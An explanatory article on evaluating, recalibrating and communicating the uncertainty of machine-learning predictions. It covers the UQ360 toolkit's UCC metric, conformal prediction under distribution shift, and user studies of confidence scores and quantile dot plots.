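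Each model needs its own reference because the width of an interval also depends on how accurate the predictions are. A constant band that misses 5% must be wider when the errors are larger, so the bands of 2.2 and 1.7 show that the Gaussian process made larger errors than the boosted trees. Comparing 1.4 directly with 2.6 would mix the accuracy of the predictions with the quality of the intervals. Navrátil and colleagues conclude that the raw widths are not comparable. That is right for judging an interval method, but a user choosing between complete systems can reasonably prefer the narrower interval at equal coverage, whatever the reason for it. Here the Gaussian process has the narrower intervals, both in raw width and relative to its constant band. However, its task was easy because the researchers drew the true function from a Gaussian process.

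### The Uncertainty Characteristics Curve

The 5% miss rate was a choice, and another choice could reverse the ranking. The Uncertainty Characteristics Curve (UCC) covers all of them. It multiplies the distance from each prediction to its bounds by a factor *k*, so that the interval becomes

[*ŷ* − *k* *ẑ*ˡ, *ŷ* + *k* *ẑ*ᵘ]

where *ẑ*ˡ and *ẑ*ᵘ are the original distances to the lower and upper bounds. For each *k*, the curve plots the miss rate (1 minus coverage) against the bandwidth, which is half the average width. A small *k* gives narrow intervals that miss nearly everything, and a large *k* gives wide ones that miss nothing. A curve closer to the origin is better.

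You don't need to try every value of *k*. Each test point has a critical scale, the *k* at which its interval just reaches the true value. For flat 1 in set A it is 2/20 = 0.1, and for flat 6 it is 24/20 = 1.2. The ten critical scales, in order, give the whole curve. The area under it equals the average of the ten corresponding bandwidths. Set A has a bandwidth of 44 and its critical scales average 0.6, so its area is 26.4. For a constant band, the area is simply the average error, which is 27. The gain is

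gain = (*A*_const − *A*_model) / *A*_const = (27 − 26.4) / 27 ≈ 2%

This is surprisingly low. A constant band needs a width of $128,000 to cover nine of the ten sales, against $88,000 for set A, a gain of 31%. But at high miss rates the constant band does better. With a bandwidth of $16,000 it covers six sales, mostly flats, while set A, shrunk to the same bandwidth, covers only three because most of its width goes to farmhouses. The full area averages over both cases.

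The result for the ten sales holds more generally. Navrátil and colleagues assume that errors follow a location-scale model, *y* = *ŷ* + *ẑε*, in which *ẑ* is the half-width and *ε* is a random factor with the same distribution for every input. If a model gets every *ẑ* exactly right, its area in a large sample is the average of *ẑ* times the average of |*ε*|. The constant band's area is the average of |*ẑε*|, which is the same because *ẑ* and *ε* are independent. Perfectly proportioned intervals therefore have a gain of about zero over the full range. Navrátil and colleagues suggest that zero gain may mean that the noise is equally strong everywhere, but excellent intervals can also have zero gain.

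One way around this is to use a partial area, which counts only the miss rates a user would accept. Another is to change the axes to excess and deficit. Excess is how far a covered value lies from the nearest bound, and deficit is how far a missed value lies outside the interval. UQ360's UCC class supports both methods, but its ready-made gain function has no setting for the range of miss rates.

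### What the experiments found

Navrátil and colleagues open their paper with an example that shows how much the range matters. They fitted a small Bayesian neural network to 70 points with a gap in the middle, using two methods. Variational inference is fast and approximate. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of weights in a long simulation, is slow, but researchers widely regard it as the gold standard. Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much wider intervals in the gap, as it should. Yet the log-likelihood, a common score for the probability a model gives to the test data, was slightly better for variational inference.

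| Method | Gain, all miss rates | Gain, miss rates up to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variational inference | −4.3% | −45.3% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 6.1% | 72.7% |

Both columns favour Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but only the second shows a clear difference. The comparison uses one small artificial dataset chosen to illustrate the point, so it shows that likelihood can mislead, but not how often.

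In the Gaussian process example, the full-range gain was 57.3%. For quantile regression, Navrátil and colleagues report a gain of −31.5%, but their published areas, 0.733 and 0.597, give −22.8%, which is also negative.

They also compared several kinds of interval on a noisy artificial curve, ratings of 4,897 white wines, and Boston house prices. In each column below, the intervals surround the same predictions, and a smaller area is better.

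| Intervals | Artificial curve | White wine | Boston house prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant band | 0.819 | 0.485 | 0.250 |
| Quantile regression | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| Quantile regression, weaker model | 0.939 | 0.545 | 0.527 |
| Meta-model | – | 0.478 | 0.298 |
| Random widths | 1.108 | – | – |
| Widths taken from the true errors | 0.779 | – | – |

The last row shows ideal intervals that the researchers built using the correct answers. Quantile regression still beats them on the full area because of the flaw in that measure. On the excess and deficit axes, the ideal intervals have an area of 0.001, far better than any other row.

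The meta-model, which the README's first example uses, does worse than a constant band on house prices, though the two nearly tie on the excess and deficit axes (0.037 against 0.036). On wine, the meta-model is slightly better by both measures. A developer should therefore compare a new meta-model with a constant band before relying on it, especially when the dataset is small.

On hourly traffic data, a meta-model trained jointly with the base model had a gain of 4.9%, and a network with a variance output had a gain of 3.2%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how the predictions vary, had a gain of −4.0%. With excess and deficit as the axes, the same three sets of intervals had gains of 75.5%, 42.7% and 15.5%. A gain means little without the axes and the range of miss rates used to calculate it.

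Under the location-scale assumption, scaling is the only correction, and it cannot fix an interval whose centre is wrong or whose shape changes from one input to the next. Two curves can be compared on the same graph only if their intervals surround the same predictions for the same test data. If the models make different predictions, only their gains can be compared.

### Recalibration

Once the metrics reveal a problem, recalibration can often reduce it without retraining the base model. For classifiers, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to held-out examples. If *s* is the classifier's score, the corrected probability is

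*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*a* *s* + *b*))

and only the two numbers *a* and *b* have to be learned. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can take any shape as long as it never goes down. If the system is right on 60% of held-out cases with scores around 95%, the staircase has a height of 60% there.

Isotonic regression's staircase can correct distortions that Platt scaling's S-curve can't, but with few examples it also fits random noise. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that isotonic regression improved ECE by an average of 22% over Platt scaling and gave the best result in 18 of 20 conditions on an artificial dataset. Isotonic regression is the default in UQ360's classification tool, which, according to CliMB's copy, wraps a scikit-learn class and extends it to models from other libraries.

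In CliMB's copy, the auxiliary interval predictor works while the main model is being fitted, so a team can't use it on a finished model without changing that model.

UCC recalibration provides the scaling step missing from the README's meta-model example. The developer builds the curve on held-out data and chooses a target miss rate, and UQ360 returns the *k* that achieves it. All later intervals use the same *k*. The class can instead find a constant to add to every interval or, for users who can decide how much miss rate and bandwidth each matter, the setting that minimises a weighted sum of the two.

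### Conformal prediction

UCC scaling does not guarantee the target coverage on new data. If the ten sales above were the held-out set, it would choose *k* = 1.0 for 90% intervals, since that covers nine of the ten. But a new sale's critical scale is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh among the now 11 sales, so the chance that its interval covers it is only 9/11, or about 82%.

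Conformal prediction corrects for this. For coverage of 1 − *α* with *n* held-out examples, it uses the critical scale at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With ten sales and a 90% target, it uses the tenth, *k* = 1.2, and the chance of covering a new sale rises to 10/11, or 91%. A 95% target would require an eleventh critical scale, but there are only ten, so only an infinite interval guarantees that coverage. With 1,000 held-out examples, the two methods give nearly the same *k*.

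The benefit is a guarantee that holds for any sample size and any base model:

P(*y* lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping held-out and new examples would not change their joint probability. A developer can easily break this condition when the data contain many measurements of each engine, as in Lawal and colleagues' study. When they put measurements from the same engine in both the training and the calibration set, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage across all examples, so coverage can be 95% for flats and 80% for farmhouses.

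UQ360's *Algorithms* page lists UCC recalibration but not conformal prediction. Chemprop, a package for predicting the properties of molecules, offers scaling, Platt, isotonic and conformal calibrators. A UQ360 user can add conformal prediction in a few lines of code by computing the critical scales and picking the right one.

### When the data change

Neither method helps much when the new data differ from the held-out data. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. On new data of the same kind, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. The researchers then tested the models on conditions absent from the training data, such as older concrete, faster ships or a new engine fault. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

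Tree-based models, like the one in the README, did especially badly outside their training range. In one test, the models had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. Trees repeat the last value they learned, so they predicted about 22.8 kWh per square metre when the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not shift either and covered only 2% to 4% of the true values. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it had set the interval width using data on which the predictions were still good.

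The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data and can decline to answer. It declined 98% of the time on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Declining is safe, but it leaves nearly all the decisions on those datasets to someone else.

Results from other fields are similar but vary widely. In *SteelAgent* (2026), conformal intervals for the strength of steel had a 90% coverage target but fell 52.4 points short on data from a new source. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight supply-chain classifiers through the Covid-19 pandemic, also with a 90% target. Coverage dropped by 77.1 points for one and 0.1 for another. Standard tests for changed data detected a change for all eight, so their results could not be used to predict which classifiers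 would fail. The classifiers that relied heavily on a single input tended to lose the most coverage.

A change in the data can also make intervals too wide. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation in which the new inputs came mostly from a region with little noise. Coverage rose from 90% to 94.6%, and the intervals were about 18% wider than necessary.

Recalibrated classifiers have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on clear satellite images and then added heavy cloud. On the cloudy images, the ECE was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe image corruption, recalibration can worsen a model's calibration, and isotonic regression loses much of its advantage over simpler methods. Such failures were easy to overlook for years because, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset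 shift in image classification?* (2025) points out, most researchers tested new calibration methods only on data like those used for calibration.

A developer can check for the problem before release by splitting the data along the variable that will change. For house prices, that means calibrating on older sales and testing on the latest ones, or holding out a whole district for testing. After release, new cases with known outcomes give the best warning. Lawal and colleagues found that models whose prediction errors grew more tended to lose more coverage, so even a few dozen recent sales with unusually large errors are a reason to stop trusting the intervals.

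## Communicating uncertainty to the people who use a model

Ghosh and colleagues warn that even a highly accurate uncertainty estimate can mislead people if developers communicate it poorly. UQ360 therefore lets developers present uncertainty as confidence scores for classifiers, and as numerical ranges, visual intervals, density plots or quantile dot plots for models that predict a number.

### One house price in each format

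Suppose again that a model values a house at $400,000, with a 90% interval from $360,000 to $440,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, a buyer could see the same estimate in any of these forms:

| Format | What the buyer sees |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence score | "Will it sell for more than $410,000? No (66% confidence)" |
| Numerical range | "$360,000 to $440,000 (90% probability)" |
| Visual interval | A point at $400,000 on a price axis, with a bar from $360,000 to $440,000 |
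| Density plot | A bell-shaped curve with its peak at $400,000 |
| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots stacked along a price axis |

In a quantile dot plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. The software cuts the distribution into 20 equally likely slices and puts one dot in the middle of each. Random draws would be simpler, but the picture would change every time. For this house, the lowest dot is at about $352,000 and the highest at about $448,000. Sorted into columns $20,000 wide and turned on their side, the dots look like this:

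| Sale price | Dots |
| --- | --- |
| $350,000 to $370,000 | ●● |
| $370,000 to $390,000 | ●●●●● |
| $390,000 to $410,000 | ●●●●●● |
| $410,000 to $430,000 | ●●●●● |
| $430,000 to $450,000 | ●● |

A buyer with $430,000 to spend counts two dots above that amount, so the chance that the house will cost too much is about 2 in 20, or 10% (the exact figure is 11%). A buyer with $410,000 counts seven dots and gets 35%, compared with an exact 34%. The middle 18 of the 20 dots correspond to the original 90% interval. Neither buyer could work out their own risk from that interval alone, because it fixes one level of risk for everyone.

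UQ360's plotting function draws a density curve and adds dots only if the developer asks for them. By default it uses 20 dots in seven columns; the example above uses five columns to give rounder numbers. The function also needs the full probability distribution of the price. With the README's meta-model, the developer has to assume the distribution's shape, such as the bell curve used here. A symmetrical shape would hide lopsided errors from the buyer.

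Another function plots the prediction and its bounds across the range of one input, such as floor area, and can draw the epistemic bounds separately. The plot helps an analyst see where the model needs more data, but it is of little use to a buyer interested in one house.

### The guidance and the case for showing uncertainty

IBM's psychology-based guidance on choosing a format for communicating uncertainty applies to every algorithm in the package, according to the launch announcement quoted in insideHPC's *IBM Releases AI Toolkit for Deep Learning Uncertainties* (2021). The formats range from concise descriptions to detailed visualisations. But neither the paper nor the plotting functions' documentation explains which format suits which user or task, so a developer working from those two sources has to turn to the research behind them.

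*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should show users a model's uncertainty as well as explain its predictions. It observes that most work on making models transparent focuses on explanations, but that an explanation may not be enough to tell a user that the model is wrong or has too little information about the case. Three of the UQ360 authors, Zhang, Liao and Sattigeri, contributed to the paper.

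The running example is a model that diagnoses breast cancer. If the training data include few young patients, the model may make more mistakes on them, and high epistemic uncertainty would reveal the lack of data. A doctor who gives every prediction the same weight will rely too much on the model's wrong predictions and too little on its correct ones.

Bhatt and colleagues also describe how a display can backfire. Suppose a model estimates the stage of a cancer and shows 95% intervals. Many healthy patients might have intervals that include early-stage cancer, and doctors who see this all the time may start to override the model in every case. They suggest that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the distribution, might work better. This range would look more precise but would miss the true value half the time, so doctors would need to know what it represents.

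A single measure of uncertainty is sometimes enough. For example, a system that only has to decide whether to call in a doctor doesn't need the full distribution.

### An experiment with confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether confidence scores help people decide when to rely on a model. They recruited 72 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's value for eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how many out of ten people with each value earned more than $50,000.

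After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

The researchers varied three things, which gave eight groups of nine people:

- Some participants saw the model's confidence and others did not. The score took the form of a frequency, for example that the model is right 8 times out of 10 on similar people.
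- Some saw the model's prediction, while others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing it.
- For some, the model used all eight attributes. For others it lacked marital status, the most important one, and the researchers told them so.

The model's confidence scores were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were more common than in the census data. This lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75%.

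Participants without confidence scores relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Those with scores relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80%, but below that level the scores made little difference. This interaction between showing the score and the confidence level was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The pattern also appeared among people who could not see the prediction. It is an example of trust calibration, which means relying on a model more when it is more likely to be right.

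However, the final answers were no more accurate with the scores than without them. Participants already mostly agreed with the model when it was confident, so the score could change few answers. The cases where the model was unsure were hard for people too. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so anyone who used the score alone to decide when to override the model would have done worse, on average, than someone who accepted every prediction.

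Confidence scores should be more useful to people who know something the model does not, as a dermatologist may. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the model, but this lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the participants' extra knowledge was of little use. Their explanation for why the scores produced no gain is plausible but untested.

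Ghosh and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that accurate, well-communicated uncertainty is crucial for better decisions with AI. The experiment supports the claim that people adjust their reliance on a model according to its confidence score, but it found no improvement in their decisions.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

In a second experiment, nine new participants saw an explanation of each prediction instead of a confidence score. The explanation was a bar chart showing how strongly each attribute pushed the prediction towards a higher or lower income. Zhang and colleagues compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw confidence scores and one that saw only the prediction.

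The explanations had no visible effect on when people relied on the model. Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the model's answer significantly more often than either other group, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from explanations, and another kind of chart might have worked better.

The charts may explain the result. To see that the model's confidence was low, a participant had to add up the bars in both directions and notice that they nearly cancelled out. A participant who only glanced at the chart would more likely focus on the longest bar. In two low-confidence cases that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, that bar was marital status, which is a sensible reason to predict a high income whether the model's confidence is high or low.

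They also reexamined an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations had seemed to help. The model in that study detected deceptive texts with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% for people. Explanations made participants accept more of the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This raised their accuracy because the model was so much better at the task than they were. A developer who measured only accuracy or overall trust would have missed that participants had not learned when to doubt the model.

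### Dot plots and bus arrivals

In 2016, Kay, Kola and colleagues introduced quantile dot plots in *When (ish) is My Bus?* as a format for phone apps that predict bus arrival times. They first surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app with live arrival predictions. Some had missed a bus because the app reported a delay and the bus then made up the time.

The main experiment had 541 participants, 90% of whom already used the app. Each saw four displays: a density plot, a dot plot with 20 dots, a dot plot with 100 dots, and a plot with 50 thin stripes. They answered questions such as how likely the bus was to arrive within ten minutes, which would matter if they wanted to buy a coffee first. The researchers compared their answers with the true probabilities.

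People slightly overestimated the chance with all four displays, so the displays differed mainly in how consistent the answers were. For a true chance of 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density plot or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes. Kay and colleagues think 20 dots work better than 100 because people recognise groups of up to about five items without counting them. With 100 dots, people probably gave up counting and judged the area instead, as they would with a density plot.

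Participants were also more confident in their answers with 20 dots, and the more confident answers tended to be somewhat more accurate. But they found the density plot more attractive, rating it 66 out of 100 against 43 for the 20 dots. The 20 dots improved precision by only one to three percentage points, so a designer could reasonably choose the density plot for an app that people are free to stop using.

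These results support UQ360's default of 20 dots, but not its choice to leave the dots off unless a developer asks for them. They provide less evidence about the toolkit's other formats. Kay and colleagues did not test numerical ranges or bars, and they showed the dots alone, whereas UQ360 draws them on top of a density curve.

The experiment also measured how well people read probabilities, but someone can read a plot correctly and still make a poor decision. For UQ360's dot plots, Ghosh and colleagues cite a later study by Fernandes, Walls, Munson, Hullman and Kay (2018). According to its title, quantile dot plots or cumulative probability curves "improve transit decision-making".

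Kay and colleagues cite an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which participants had to decide, on a budget, when to salt roads against ice. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best choice. Kay and colleagues suggest that people lose faith in advice after it leads to a few unnecessary precautions, whereas people who see a probability expect some precautions to be unnecessary.

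### When people ignore, misread or over-trust the display

Some people don't want to see uncertainty. In the bus study, a minority found a single arrival time sufficient, and a smaller group objected to more information. Five of them feared that they would become responsible for wrong decisions, and one preferred to be able to "just blame the app". Even willing users can overlook the uncertainty if the single prediction stands out too much. Kay and colleagues put the predicted minutes at the edge of the screen, away from the probabilities, but concluded that users would give the probabilities too little attention, so they moved the number onto the plot.

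Reported effects on reliance also vary. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* contrasts two studies. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when participants also knew the model's overall accuracy, while Lim and Dey (2011) found that displays of high uncertainty significantly reduced trust. Knowledge of overall accuracy probably does not fully explain the difference, because participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had learned how accurate the model was on their last ten practice cases and still responded strongly to the scores.

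Visual intervals are especially easy to misread. A bar can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and many people cannot tell which unless it is clearly labelled. Probabilities can be easier to understand as frequencies. Scientific American gives the example of "three out of 10" instead of 30%, which may be easier perhaps because people meet countable things in everyday life. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Systems*, people with little expertise are more likely to accept bad advice, which gives designers a reason to emphasise uncertainty, but a detailed display is also more likely to overwhelm them.

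Over-trust is the most serious of these problems when the scores are too high, as in the example of the nurse. Participants in the income experiment relied on accurate scores when they delegated cases, but they would probably have relied on inflated scores just as readily.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives examples of hedged language, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", which can make users less likely to accept wrong answers. It also warns that hedging can backfire and tells developers to test it with the system's actual users.

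The same advice applies to UQ360. Ghosh and colleagues report no user test of their guidance, and the experiments by Zhang, Kay and their colleagues tested individual displays but did not have developers choose among them. A team can adapt the income experiment to its own product by asking users for their own estimate, then showing the model's prediction with or without its uncertainty, and recording the final decision. It should measure whether users rely more on the better predictions and whether their decisions improve, since reliance can improve without better decisions.
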